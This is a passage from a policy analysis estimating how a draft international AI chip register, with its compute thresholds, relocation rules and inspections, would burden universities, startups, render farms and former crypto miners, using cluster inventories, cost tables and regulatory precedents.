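DHinfra.at is a cluster for the digital humanities, the use of computing to study texts, images and other cultural records. Its main site is at the University of Graz, and a second is at the University for Continuing Education Krems, about 150 kilometers away. Researchers use it for work such as reading old handwriting, classifying images and analyzing digitized newspapers. It is close enough to the threshold that small differences in the definition determine whether it is covered.

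*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) lists the chips at both sites as of September 2026. Graz has 12 H200 NVLs, four RTX PRO 6000s and four L40Ss, with seven more RTX PRO 6000s on order. Krems has six H200 NVLs. The H200 NVL, a version for ordinary air-cooled servers, performs about 835.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is slower than the SXM version. Its Total Processing Performance (TPP) is 835.5 × 16 = 13,368, or 0.84 of an H100. An L40S, at 362 trillion operations a second, has a TPP of 5,792.

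| Holding | Calculation | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz, H200 NVL | 12 × 13,368 | 160,416 | 10.1 |
| Graz, RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 8,064 | 32,256 | 2.0 |
| Graz, L40S | 4 × 5,792 | 23,168 | 1.5 |
| **Graz now** | | **215,840** | **13.6** |
| On order for Graz | 7 × 8,064 | 56,448 | 3.6 |
| **Graz after delivery** | | **272,288** | **17.2** |
| **Krems** | 6 × 13,368 | **80,208** | **5.1** |
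| **Both sites now** | | **296,048** | **18.7** |
| **Both sites after delivery** | | **352,496** | **22.3** |

Graz alone is now below the threshold of 253,440 TPP but will cross it when the fifth of the seven new cards arrives. Krems alone is far below the threshold, but the sites together already exceed it.

The inventory lists only one server with eight H200s, but Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues write that each of their largest models fills an eight-H200 server, which suggests there may be a second. If so, Graz alone has about 20 H100-equivalents.

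Whether the sites count together depends on the meaning of "networked to perform workloads together". Users at both sites log in through the same national identity system, and a high-speed research link connects the two, but the paper describes no job that runs on both sets of chips at once. Coordinated use of the GPUs in Krems is still in development. On a narrow reading, the sites become one cluster only when someone runs a job across them. On a broad reading, a common system for assigning jobs to either site would be enough, and the rule would apply more clearly as the two universities integrated their machines.

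Under the draft's bandwidth test, the sites could also count as one cluster if the link between Graz and Krems exceeds 25 gigabits per second, even if they never share a job. Graz's internal network runs at 400 gigabits per second, but the paper doesn't give a speed for the link to Krems.

The revised definition in the later text by Scher and colleagues also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Graz's present cards have 2,268 gigabytes, so Graz would be covered today, even without Krems or the new order. Krems, with 846, would still be exempt on its own. An H200 has 141 gigabytes instead of the H100's 80, so ten H200s exceed the memory limit, whereas it takes 17 of the SXM version to exceed the limit on computing speed. Sydney's 108 old V100s would also be covered, because they have 1,728 gigabytes even if each is the smaller,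 16-gigabyte version.

If a national rule classed the RTX PRO 6000 as a workstation card and left it out of the count, the delivery would not change Graz's total on the speed test, which would stay at 11.6 H100-equivalents.

The Graz cluster seems to pose little danger on any of these readings. All its chips, working together at the speed the drafters assume, would need almost nine days to reach even 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring of training begins. The cluster mainly runs existing models for users.

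DHinfra.at could meet some of the duties easily. Its scheduling software already tracks each GPU and keeps a job history, and changes such as adding a user or project leave a record of who approved them and why. The draft's 14-day notice for transfers would hardly matter because the project buys through EU-wide tenders, one of which needed a second round.

Staff time is a bigger problem. Four or five developers run the system, and their combined hours equal about one and a half full-time jobs. If registration, inspections and questions from the authorities took a tenth of a full-time job, they would take about 7% of the team's time. The same work would take a negligible share of staff time at a center the size of TACC.

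Moving the machines to another city would make little noticeable difference to the most popular use of DHinfra.at, which is sending requests over the web to a model it hosts. But the servers load models from a shared store of 22 drives over a very fast internal network, which takes about five seconds for a 140-gigabyte model. The team would have to move that store as well or accept slower loading. Krems also provides virtual machines for particular projects, and separating these from its GPUs would take further work.

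### Duties that are hard for a university

Control of a university's chips is often split among several parties. About 70% of American universities in the top category for research activity run "condo" programs, according to Shu and colleagues. In a typical program, a professor pays for a server, the computing center runs it, and the professor's group gets priority while other people use the idle time. Some departments insist on keeping administrative control of their machines, so the center that files the register might not be able to confirm what those machines are running.

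Paying for a GPU does not always mean owning it, either. The University of Florida sells research groups a five-year share of a GPU for $1,200, or a one-year share for $260. These prices are too low to buy the chip, so groups are paying for a place in the queue. If groups had to report the GPUs they had paid for to a register, the same hardware would be counted twice.

The draft can also treat separately owned machines as one cluster because of their location or network links. Boston University, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Yale and the University of Massachusetts share a data center in Holyoke, where each has its own section. Under the draft's co-location test they would form one covered cluster, although the center could report for all of them. Shu and colleagues find that campus clusters usually have network links of 100 to 200 gigabits a second, at least four times the draft's limit. A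 department that connects its one exempt server to the central system could therefore make that server part of a covered cluster.

This conflicts with a common remedy for the shortage of academic computing power. Shu and colleagues recommend that universities pool their scattered GPUs and use idle ones. One project they describe linked more than 600 computers in student laboratories and gained almost a million processor-core hours a year. If a similar project linked 48 computers with RTX 4090 gaming cards, and those cards counted as AI chips, the result would be a covered cluster, even though each computer alone was far below the threshold. Universities would therefore have a reason not to connect them.

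The hardware in university clusters changes often. Shu and colleagues put the usual replacement cycle at three to five years. At that rate, a university with 756 GPUs, like the academic cluster in the table above, would replace roughly 40 to 60 of them in an average quarter. Each replacement would require one new entry in the register and one approved transfer or certified destruction. Centers also alter working systems at short notice. While preparing for Horizon, TACC added 72 Blackwell GPUs (about 160 H100-equivalents) to an older machine, Vista, so that scientists could test their software.

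Declaring what the chips are doing would be harder than listing them. Marlowe had served more than 200 research groups by late November 2026. Software can also divide a single H200 among several users at once. At DHinfra.at, researchers elsewhere can send work to a model without having an account on the cluster, so the operators may know only which project a request came from. If inspectors wanted every job explained, the center would have to ask people at other institutions.

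A monitoring experiment suggests that collecting data would take little processing power or storage. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of those 756 GPUs every second for 31 days to study wasted electricity. Their software used less than 0.05% of each server's processor capacity and produced at most 100 megabytes of compressed records per server per day. They measured power, arithmetic activity, memory use and network traffic, which an inspector might also want to know.

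But Lei and colleagues identified training jobs mainly by searching the information attached to each job for keywords, and they considered the resulting grouping rough. Someone could hide a training run from this search by giving it a misleading name. The study wasn't designed to detect concealment, so it doesn't show whether power and traffic measurements could expose such a run. An inspector who couldn't rely on those measurements would need to look at the code, which would make it difficult for a university to meet its privacy obligations.

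Lei and colleagues consulted the heads of research groups, let users opt out and removed details that could identify a researcher. An enforcement system could hardly let users opt out, and inspectors would need to know who ran a suspicious job. Even a log of only job names and times could reveal unpublished research to a competitor.

American universities also hold legally protected data, including patient records covered by health-privacy law and sensitive federal information under rules that limit who may see it. Many keep such data in separate, secured systems, such as Princeton's Citadel and a restricted section of Florida's HiPerGator. Stanford's Marlowe accepts only data that the university classes as low or moderate risk. Under the draft, a university that trained a model above 10²² FLOP on patient records would have to give the data to inspectors, including Chinese officials in the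 United States. Either Congress would have to change the privacy rules, or negotiators would have to let inspectors check such runs without reading the data.

Relocation would probably be less trouble for large centers than it first appears. Horizon is in a commercial data center in Round Rock, outside Austin, and Marlowe is at the SLAC national laboratory rather than in a campus computer room. The universities that share the Holyoke center already use machines dozens of miles from their researchers.

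As with small companies, the exceptions are chips that serve on-site equipment, such as virtual-reality displays or a microscope that sends images to a GPU for analysis. The draft's relocation rule would cover even VISION, which the Texas A&M System calls the most powerful university supercomputer in the country on the June 2026 TOP500 ranking. VISION has 760 H100-equivalents, under the rule's limit of 1,000. A government could avoid moving it by making its present building one of the secure sites. A smaller university would be less likely to get that treatment and might have to wait for space. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on the earlier draft, acknowledges that some monitored facilities may first have to be enlarged.

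A university could avoid all these duties by selling its chips and renting from a cloud company, but most would find this expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a server with eight A100s at less than $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. Of the researchers they surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

### What comparable rules have cost universities

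No university has had to comply with a chip register, so any estimate of the burden has to be based on other rules. Two precedents are useful, one for paperwork and one for working under inspection.

In 2022 the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of American research universities, surveyed its members about new federal requirements for scientists to disclose foreign ties and outside funding. Its report, *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance*, projected an average first-year cost of more than $100,000 for smaller institutions and more than $400,000 for medium-sized and large ones. The total for all research institutions would exceed $50 million. Some of this was a one-time expense, but much would recur every year.

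These forecasts came from the institutions that would have to pay, and the association lobbies on their behalf, so the figures may be high. The disclosure rules also affect every scientist who applies for a federal grant, whereas a chip register would mostly involve a computing center and the departments that own servers, so registration alone should cost less.

The pattern of these costs probably applies to a chip register better than the amounts do. Large institutions expected to pay about four times as much as small ones, though research budgets can easily differ by a factor of ten or more. Much of the burden was therefore a fixed compliance cost, because every university had to interpret the rules, write a policy, adapt its software and train staff, and a chip register would require the same steps.

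The table compares two possible costs with two clusters, VISION and a cluster of 17 H100s, which is just above the threshold. The lower cost assumes that registration takes a quarter of the time of one employee whose pay and benefits total $120,000 a year. The higher cost uses the association's first-year figures for a small and a large institution.

| Annual or first-year cost | Share of a $530,000 cluster | Share of VISION's $45 million |
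|---|---|---|
| $30,000 for a quarter of a job | 6% | 0.07% |
| $100,000 (small) or $400,000 (large) | 19% | 0.9% |

Even if these estimates are off by a factor of two, compliance would cost the smaller university far more relative to its hardware spending. It might also have nobody to do the work. Allen and Taufer (2026) argue in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that professors at less wealthy institutions take on administrative tasks that specialists handle elsewhere, which leaves them less time for research. They raise this as a concern for the field to investigate and have not measured it. But they do report that, among 146 leading research universities, median annual spending on computing research was $6.1 million in states that receive little federal research funding and $14.9 million in the rest. A $100,000 bill would equal 1.6% of the first figure and 0.7% of the second.

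The second precedent, the regulation of "select agents", is closer to a monitored facility. Select agents are dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Congress passed laws tightening control of them in 2001 and 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Laboratories had to register, keep inventories, submit to inspections and get approval for transfers, and the people who handled the agents had to pass a government security check.

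In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the select-agent rules, as a control. They counted papers, authors and collaborations between institutions, then compared the number of papers with the research money awarded.

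After 2002, more scientists published on both pathogens and more institutions took part. Research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper laboratories, despite fears that it would. But each paper cost about two to five times as much in research funding as before. Authors also left the field at a higher rate, which did not happen in the control group.

The study cannot separate the cost of registration or inspections from other effects, so it does not justify multiplying the cost of academic AI research by two to five. Government spending on biodefense rose steeply after the anthrax letters, and a surge of money temporarily lowers the number of papers per dollar even without new rules, because laboratories take time to build and papers take time to write. Work with live pathogens also requires physical containment, which computing does not.

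The growth in anthrax research may not be repeated under the draft treaty either. Anthrax researchers received a great deal of new money along with the new rules, but the treaty offers universities no comparable funding and bans some of the research they might want to do. The select-agent laws also affected a small group of specialists, whereas Marlowe's 200 research groups come from all seven of Stanford's schools and include many people with no interest in advanced AI.

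The largest burden that Dias and colleagues found was less research for the money, which did not appear in anyone's compliance budget. The equivalent for a computing center would be chips that sit idle while a team waits for approval. A survey that asked universities only about staff and software would miss most of that cost.

### Existing inventories and export-control offices

Supporters of a register can reply that universities already do much of this tracking and could give the register the same information. US grant rules require them to record the serial number, location and condition of equipment bought with federal money, among other details, and to check those records against the equipment at least every two years. Large universities also have export-control offices, which decide whether a shipment or a foreign collaboration needs a license. Computing centers know what is in their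 servers because their scheduling software can't assign jobs without that information.

This reply is convincing for registration at a large university. The first filing would probably mostly combine existing lists, so the $30,000 estimate above is probably more accurate than the $400,000 one. A government could reduce the cost further by accepting the property records as they are.

However, property records usually treat a server as one item and may not list the eight chips inside it. The draft requires serial numbers for the chips and an update every 90 days, whereas the grant rules require a physical check only every two years. Those rules also define equipment as items that cost at least $10,000, so a $2,000 gaming card in a laboratory computer need not be recorded. If such cards count toward the threshold, a university would have to search its offices and laboratories for hardware that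 may not be in its records.

Export-control offices would be of limited help. Much of their work concerns who receives technology, and US rules exempt a large part of ordinary academic research because the results are meant for publication. Their staff have no routine reason to ask what a department runs on its GPUs. The offices could help review a sale or a transfer abroad, but they would need new staff or training to judge whether a job is training a model, and how large the model is.

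A simple change would remove much of the remaining burden. Each university would file one register, based on its existing equipment records, and leave out any machine below one H100-equivalent unless it is part of a larger cluster. The liberal arts professor's desktop, which has four RTX 3090s and a little over half the capacity of one H100, would then not be registered.

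## Startups and render farms

Two kinds of small firm can own enough graphics cards to reach a low threshold: startups that train their own models, and render farms, which compute images for film, animation and design. Small firms seldom have the federal equipment inventory or export-control officer that would help a large university comply, so registration would probably fall to the engineer who installed the machines.

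### Startups that own their machines

The driver-assistance company comma.ai trains its models in a data center in its San Diego office. It has 600 GPUs in 75 machines, which it built itself to a design called the tinybox pro. A related company, tiny corp, sells a machine of that name with eight RTX 4090 gaming cards. In November 2024, Tom's Hardware gave the machine's price as $40,000 and its speed as 1.36 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second.

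If comma.ai's machines contain the same cards, its cluster comes to 103 H100-equivalents at tiny corp's speed (75 × 1,360 × 16 = 1,632,000 TPP) or 200 at the card's peak speed (600 × 5,285 = 3,171,000 TPP). The two speeds probably differ because an RTX 4090 runs at half its peak when it keeps running totals in more precise 32-bit numbers. The draft agreement doesn't specify which speed counts, so a company could own 11 of these machines without registering if the lower speed applies, but only five if the peak speed does.

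On either count, comma.ai is far above the thresholds of 16, 24 and 48 H100-equivalents if gaming cards qualify as AI chips. If the law covered only chips marketed for data centers, the company would have nothing to register. That would leave a sizable gap, because a cluster of 103 to 200 H100s reaches the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in two to four months at the speed the drafters assume. Gaming cards would take longer, but comma.ai already trains models across many of them at once.

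Under the draft, the company would also have to move its GPUs. They train directly on raw driving data, which they read from three petabytes of storage at about a terabyte a second, so the storage would have to move too. Fans cool the company's building by drawing in San Diego's mild air, an arrangement that would be useless at another site.

Declaring jobs would also be awkward. In the company's most complex training runs, some machines simulate driving with the newest version of the model while others train on the results, so an inspector trying to separate training from ordinary use would find both in one job. The whole cluster would also take only 14 to 27 hours to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires advance approval.

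Fortune (2026) describes a smaller owner, Acres, a land-data startup with about 70 employees. Acres bought two NVIDIA machines in 2024 and had ordered two more by March 2026. Its founder, Carter Malloy, finds training on them cheaper and faster than in the cloud, and was running new cables through the office ceiling to connect them directly to the data scientists' computers. Moving the machines to a monitored facility would undo that work.

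Fortune doesn't name the model, and whether Acres exceeds the threshold depends on it. If each machine is a server with eight H100s, Acres started with exactly 16 H100-equivalents, the most the draft leaves unregulated, and its second order took it to 32. If each has a single GPU, all four together are far below the threshold.

### Render farms

Render farms have a commercial reason to buy gaming cards. *RTX 5090 Cluster Performance*, a guide from Super Renders Farm, which rents out rendering capacity, argues that these cards give the most rendering speed for the money and that data-center chips such as the H100 have little advantage in the two GPU rendering programs it discusses most. The guide describes a cluster of 20 machines with one RTX 5090 each, which comes to 8.5 H100-equivalents.

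Super Renders Farm's machines hold two cards each, according to its guide *What Is a GPU Render Farm?*. Twenty such machines would have 40 cards, or 16.9 H100-equivalents, and would cross the threshold. Neither guide gives the company's total number of GPUs, so its legal position is unclear.

The table compares these holdings with three possible thresholds. It assumes that gaming cards count, and it treats Acres's machines as H100 servers for illustration.

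| Holding | H100-equivalents | Above 16? | Above 24? | Above 48? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai, 600 cards | 103 to 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acres, two servers | 16 | No | No | No |
| Acres, four servers | 32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Render cluster, 20 RTX 5090s | 8.5 | No | No | No |
| Render cluster, 40 RTX 5090s | 16.9 | Yes | No | No |
| Render cluster, 60 RTX 5090s | 25.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
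| One server with eight B200s | 18.2 | Yes | No | No |

A threshold of 24 would exempt the 40-card render cluster and the firm with one B200 server. A threshold of 48 would exempt every holding in the table except comma.ai's. A render farm would need 114 RTX 5090s to cross that threshold.

TPP is a poor measure of a render farm's work. It reflects a card's matrix arithmetic, which matters little for traditional rendering, although some programs use it to remove grain from finished images. About 70% of the jobs at Super Renders Farm don't use a GPU. But the owner or an intruder could still use the cards to train a model, so the drafters would have some reason to count them.

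Monitoring could be fairly simple on a managed render farm, where customers upload a scene and never control the machine. The farm runs each job in a specified version of one of a few rendering programs, and its scheduler records which machine handles which frames. An inspector could check that only programs on a permitted list were running. A company that rents out bare GPU machines knows much less about what its machines are running, because its customers install their own software.

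Relocation would also be less disruptive for a render farm than for comma.ai. Twenty RTX 5090s and their supporting equipment draw about 18 kilowatts, and Super Renders Farm says most dedicated clusters are already in colocation centers (buildings that rent out space, power and cooling for customers' own machines). The farm would still have to move its shared storage with the cards, because a single frame may need 2 to 8 gigabytes of data.

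### Firms that rent instead

A firm that rents GPUs from a provider would not have to register them. The provider owns the chips and knows where they are, so it would file the declaration and admit the inspectors. Hydra Host's *NVIDIA RTX 4090* lists a server in Florida with eight RTX 4090 cards for $0.45 per card-hour. A startup could rent six of these servers, which together just exceed the threshold, without having to keep a register.

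The draft's approval rule for training would still apply to the customer, who has the code and data to show inspectors. The provider might also raise its prices to cover its own compliance costs.

Renting six of these servers around the clock would cost about $189,000 a year, while six tinybox pros cost $240,000 to buy at the 2024 price. A firm that used its machines constantly would recover the purchase price in about 15 months, not counting electricity and staff. By its own estimate, comma.ai has spent about $5 million on its data center and would have paid more than $25 million to do the same work in the cloud. For a firm with irregular demand, renting may already be cheaper, and a register would make renting even more attractive.

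### A cost estimate for one B200 server

One server with eight B200s is the smallest standard purchase that crosses the draft's threshold, so it is a useful test of the burden on a small firm. No government has estimated what a chip register would cost. The best official benchmark for the paperwork is the US register of company owners, for which the Treasury published detailed estimates (Federal Register, 2023).

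The Treasury expected a firm with a simple ownership structure to spend 90 minutes on its first report and 40 minutes on each update. For a firm with a complex structure, it expected 650 and 170 minutes. Its dollar figures imply a labor cost of about $57 an hour. For the complex structure, they also include $2,000 beyond staff time for the first report, presumably for professional advice.

The estimate for the server uses those times, rounded up. All other figures in the table are assumptions, including the server's price of $450,000. Labor costs $60 an hour in the low case and $120 in the high case. The server needs 15 kilowatts of colocation capacity, at $150 or $350 per kilowatt per month, including electricity. The firm saves the electricity the server would have used at its office, an average of 10 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

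| First-year cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | 2 hours: $120 | 11 hours and $2,000 for advice: $3,320 |
| Four quarterly updates | 3 hours: $180 | 12 hours: $1,440 |
| Transfer notices | One, 2 hours: $120 | Four, 16 hours: $1,920 |
| Inspections | One, one person for a day: $480 | Two, two people for two days each: $7,680 |
| **Paperwork and inspections** | **$900 (0.2% of price)** | **$14,360 (3.2%)** |
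| Moving the server | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Colocation for a year | $27,000 | $63,000 |
| Office electricity saved | −$13,000 | −$13,000 |
| **Total if the server must move** | **$17,900 (4%)** | **$79,360 (18%)** |

Relocation makes up more than 80% of the total in both cases. A rule that required only registration and an occasional inspection would cost this firm between $900 and $14,360 in the first year. If the firm had to move the server, it would also pay about $15,000 to $61,000 in every later year. Over five years, the high case would total 72% of the server's price.

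The burden depends heavily on where the server is now. Eight B200s produce more heat than many offices can remove, so some owners already pay for colocation. If the authorities approved that building as a monitored facility, such a firm would face little beyond the paperwork. If it had to change buildings, it would pay mainly for the move and any difference in rent. A firm like Acres, which keeps its machines in its own office, would pay the full relocation cost.

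The server's price matters less. At $350,000, the high case rises to 23% of the price, and at $550,000 it falls to 14%.

Waiting could cost more than the paperwork. If the server loses its value evenly over four years, it loses about $4,300 in two weeks. A single repair that left it idle for the draft's 14-day notice period would cost almost five times as much as all the paperwork in the low case. A firm with only one server could not shift the work to other machines, as a large owner could.

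A render farm with 37 RTX 5090s is exempt and one with 38 is not, so the last card brings the whole cluster under the rule. Super Renders Farm charges $5.17 per card-hour, so a card working nonstop would bring in about $45,000 a year. On the same figures, paperwork would cost between 2% and 32% of that revenue, or up to 63% if the card worked half the time. In the high case, many farms might stop at 37 cards or rent extra capacity in busy weeks. Others might be tempted to split the farm by putting the next 37 cards in a different building under a different company.

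### Whether small firms bear the heaviest burden

The best broad evidence for the United States complicates the argument, common among critics of regulation, that small firms suffer most because compliance has fixed costs. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for work required by government rules.

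Researchers scored descriptions of 19,636 job tasks by how closely each task related to regulation. They combined the scores into a figure for each occupation, then applied those figures to federal survey data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by their most conservative measure, and 3.33% by a broad definition that includes tax work. The national total was $239 billion in 2014.

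The share was highest at mid-sized firms. In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang report that it was about 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and 18% higher than at the largest.

The reasons for this pattern matter more for a chip register than the pattern itself. Trebbi and colleagues found that tiered exemptions shield small businesses from many rules, which helps explain why the share rises as firms grow toward 500 employees. Beyond that size, firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists. The researchers found no evidence that differences in how strictly agencies enforce the rules played a sizable role.

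Small firms therefore seem to have a lighter burden partly because lawmakers chose to give them one. A chip-count threshold exempts firms based on how many chips they own, regardless of how many people they employ, so a startup with ten people and one B200 server would get no relief for being small.

The ten-person company's paperwork could be substantial relative to its payroll. If each employee earns $150,000, the staff time would equal 0.06% of the wage bill in the low case and 0.8% in the high case. The high figure is more than half of what the average firm spends on all regulation, by the conservative measure. A company with 500 employees on the same pay would spend less than 0.02% of its wage bill on paperwork for the same server, even in the high case.

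The study also leaves out some of the costs that would matter most to a newly covered firm. It does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning a rule and setting up a system to follow it, and it excludes payments to outside lawyers and accountants. In industry surveys the researchers cite, outside advice made up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. The share could be higher for a startup with no compliance staff, as in the high case above, where the $2,000 fee is most of the cost of the first declaration.

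Relocation costs follow a different pattern because colocation prices depend on power use. At the same assumed prices, moving comma.ai's 450-kilowatt data center would add $270,000 to $1.35 million a year, after subtracting its 2025 electricity bill of about $540,000. That is 5% to 27% of the $5 million comma.ai has spent, compared with 3% to 11% for the firm with one server. Comma.ai's share is larger mainly because gaming cards use more electricity per dollar of hardware. The top of its range is likely too high, since a customer of its size could probably negotiate a lower rate.

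The draft would therefore produce a hump like the one Trebbi and colleagues found. Firms below 16 H100-equivalents would not have to keep a register. Firms just above the line would pay the most for paperwork relative to their hardware, and firms like comma.ai could pay as much or more to relocate. The largest data centers could usually stay where they are.

### The US register of company owners

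The United States recently tried to register small firms on a much larger scale. The Corporate Transparency Act became law on January 1, 2021. It required companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Congress wanted to stop criminals from hiding money behind anonymous shell companies.

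The duty took effect in January 2024 and fell mostly on small firms. One of the law's 23 exemptions covered operating companies with more than 20 full-time employees and $5 million in sales, because they were unlikely to be shell companies. A chip-count threshold would instead exempt those with the fewest chips.

FinCEN expected 32.6 million firms to file in the first year and about 5 million new ones in each later year. It estimated that 59% had the simplest structure, with one owner who also set up the company, and that such a firm would spend about $85 on its first report. The most complex 4.9% would spend about $2,615. First reports would cost $21.7 billion in the first year, and updates another $1 billion. The average first report would cost $667, so the large total came mainly from the number of firms.

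A chip register would involve far fewer firms. If 10,000 American firms owned enough chips to register, and each paid the high-case $14,360 for paperwork and inspections, the total would be $144 million, less than 1% of FinCEN's first-year estimate. The 10,000 figure is a guess, but it would have to be more than 100 times larger for the total to match FinCEN's.

Updates, however, would be a bigger part of the work for the chip register than for FinCEN's system. FinCEN expected 14.5 million updated reports a year after the initial filings, or fewer than one for every two firms that filed at the start. A company had to update its report only when something changed, whereas the draft agreement requires a new version of the chip register at least every 90 days. Asking owners to report changes, and otherwise to confirm their entry once a year, would make the two systems more alike.

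The ownership register soon ran into trouble in the courts. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), an alert from a law firm, traces how the duty went on and off:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 and early 2025 | Federal judges in two cases issue nationwide orders that disrupt the requirement |
| January 23, 2025 | The Supreme Court suspends one order, but the other still blocks reporting |
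| February 18, 2025 | The second judge suspends the other order, and reporting resumes |
| March 2, 2025 | The Treasury announces that it will not penalize American companies or their owners |
| Later in March 2025 | An interim rule exempts all domestic companies |
| December 2025 | A federal appeals court upholds the law against a constitutional challenge |
| August 14, 2026 | A final rule makes the exemption permanent |

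FinCEN's March 2025 rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), kept the reporting duty only for companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States. According to *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026), 99.9% of companies are now exempt. When it announced the final rule, FinCEN also promised to delete the information Americans had already submitted.

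In late October 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN exceeded its authority by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and they want the court to stop the deletion. American companies remain exempt for now but might have to report again if the states win.

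The Government Accountability Office's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) also found a procedural fault, concluding that the final rule should have had a 60-day delay before taking effect. FinCEN had claimed an exception, but the office found that it did not apply.

This history does little to support the idea that registration is too expensive for small firms, since the estimated cost for most of them was under $100. The appeals court also found that the law did not, on its face, exceed Congress's power over commerce or violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. But that ruling concerned a short report about owners, and a court could judge continuous inspection of a firm's computers quite differently.

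The stronger lesson is that unstable rules put firms that comply early at a disadvantage. Firms that filed promptly in 2024 did work that slower competitors never had to do, and the government now plans to erase what they filed. In early 2025, the duty to file returned and then lapsed again within two weeks. Those filings took only an hour or two, but if the chip rule were reversed in the same way, a company that had shipped its only server to a monitored facility would already have signed a colocation contract and rebuilt its network. Small chip owners would therefore have good reason to wait until the rules looked settled, even though the draft's 120-day deadline would require them to act.

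The reversal also shows how an exemption can remove most of a register's value. The administration presented the change as relief for millions of small business owners, but the law was specifically meant to expose small companies with few employees. A chip register is less vulnerable, because the large data centers would remain on it even if every small firm dropped out. The authorities would, however, lose track of clusters between 16 and a few hundred H100-equivalents, including some, like comma.ai's, that could finish a prohibited training run within months.

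## Cryptocurrency miners: registers in the United States and Russia

Many cryptocurrency miners own large numbers of graphics cards that they no longer need for mining. Governments have also tried to make miners report what they run. The United States sought electricity statistics from them but dropped the effort within weeks. Russia set up a register to raise tax revenue and ease the strain on its power grid, and still keeps it.

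### Why former miners own GPUs

Miners run computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to a currency's public ledger and receives new coins, a system known as proof of work. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a puzzle that depended on fast memory, which graphics cards (GPUs) have. GPU mining of Ethereum ended on September 15, 2022, when Ethereum replaced proof of work with a system that chooses who updates the ledger from among people who deposit coins as security.

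Shortly before the change, Ethereum's miners were making about 900 trillion guesses a second. An RTX 3090 makes about 120 million and an older RX 580 about 30 million, so the network had the power of 7.5 million of the newer cards or 30 million of the older ones. Some of that power came from specialized machines, but most came from GPUs. The other currencies that GPUs could mine were much too small to keep them all in use.

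Nobody appears to have counted where the cards went. Many owners sold them, often to gamers, which added to a fall in used-card prices that had begun earlier that year. Others mined smaller currencies or put their rigs in storage. Regulators who started a register now could not easily trace cards sold one at a time, but a buyer with one or two would be far below any proposed threshold. An owner who kept an entire mining farm in storage could be above a threshold without knowing it.

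Some mining companies turned to AI. CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner and became one of the largest AI cloud providers, though mainly with data-center chips bought for that purpose. The Canadian miner HIVE said in 2023 that it had about 38,000 NVIDIA GPUs, and began renting some of them to AI customers. If each GPU were rated the same as an RTX 3090, 1% of that fleet would be about 54 H100-equivalents, more than three times the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

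Bitcoin miners, by contrast, use chips that can do little except compute the one function in bitcoin's puzzle. These chips do not multiply grids of numbers, so they cannot train AI, and their Total Processing Performance (TPP) is effectively zero. A miner with 10,000 of them would have nothing to register. However, many of these chips would meet the draft's 28-nanometer criterion, so the annex would need to exclude them explicitly.

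That exclusion should cover mining machines rather than mining companies. Bitcoin sites have the power supply that AI chips need, and in 2024 the bitcoin miner Core Scientific signed long-term contracts to host CoreWeave's hardware. If a law exempted "bitcoin miners", a company could keep the exemption while replacing its mining machines with GPUs.

### Two mining farms against the threshold

Suppose one former Ethereum miner has 120 RTX 3090s and another has 500 RX 580s, and each keeps all the cards in a single building. Suppose also that gaming cards count as AI chips. The table uses the makers' power ratings, 350 watts for each RTX 3090 and 185 watts for each RX 580, and leaves out fans and other equipment.

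| | 120 RTX 3090s | 500 RX 580s |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum guesses per second | 14.4 billion | 15 billion |
| TPP | 120 × 2,272 = 272,640 | 500 × 198 = 99,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| Above 16? | Yes | No |
| Total memory | 2,880 GB | 4,000 GB |
| Power at full load | 42 kW | 92.5 kW |
| Electricity in a month of constant use | 30,660 kWh | 67,525 kWh |

The two farms would have earned almost the same from Ethereum. The second has four times as many cards and uses twice as much electricity, but it has little more than a third of the first's computing capacity. A rule based on card count or electricity use would rank them in the wrong order.

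TPP ranks them correctly, but the first farm has only 8.6 H100-equivalents and is exempt if the RTX 3090 is counted at its slower speed, which applies when running totals are kept in 32-bit numbers.

The 1,280-gigabyte memory test in the later text by Scher and colleagues would remove the distinction between the two farms, because both exceed it. Just 161 RX 580s, with eight gigabytes each, would exceed it, although together they have the computing capacity of two H100s. The test makes sense for recent chips, which can hold large models in memory, but for old mining cards it would mostly add paperwork.

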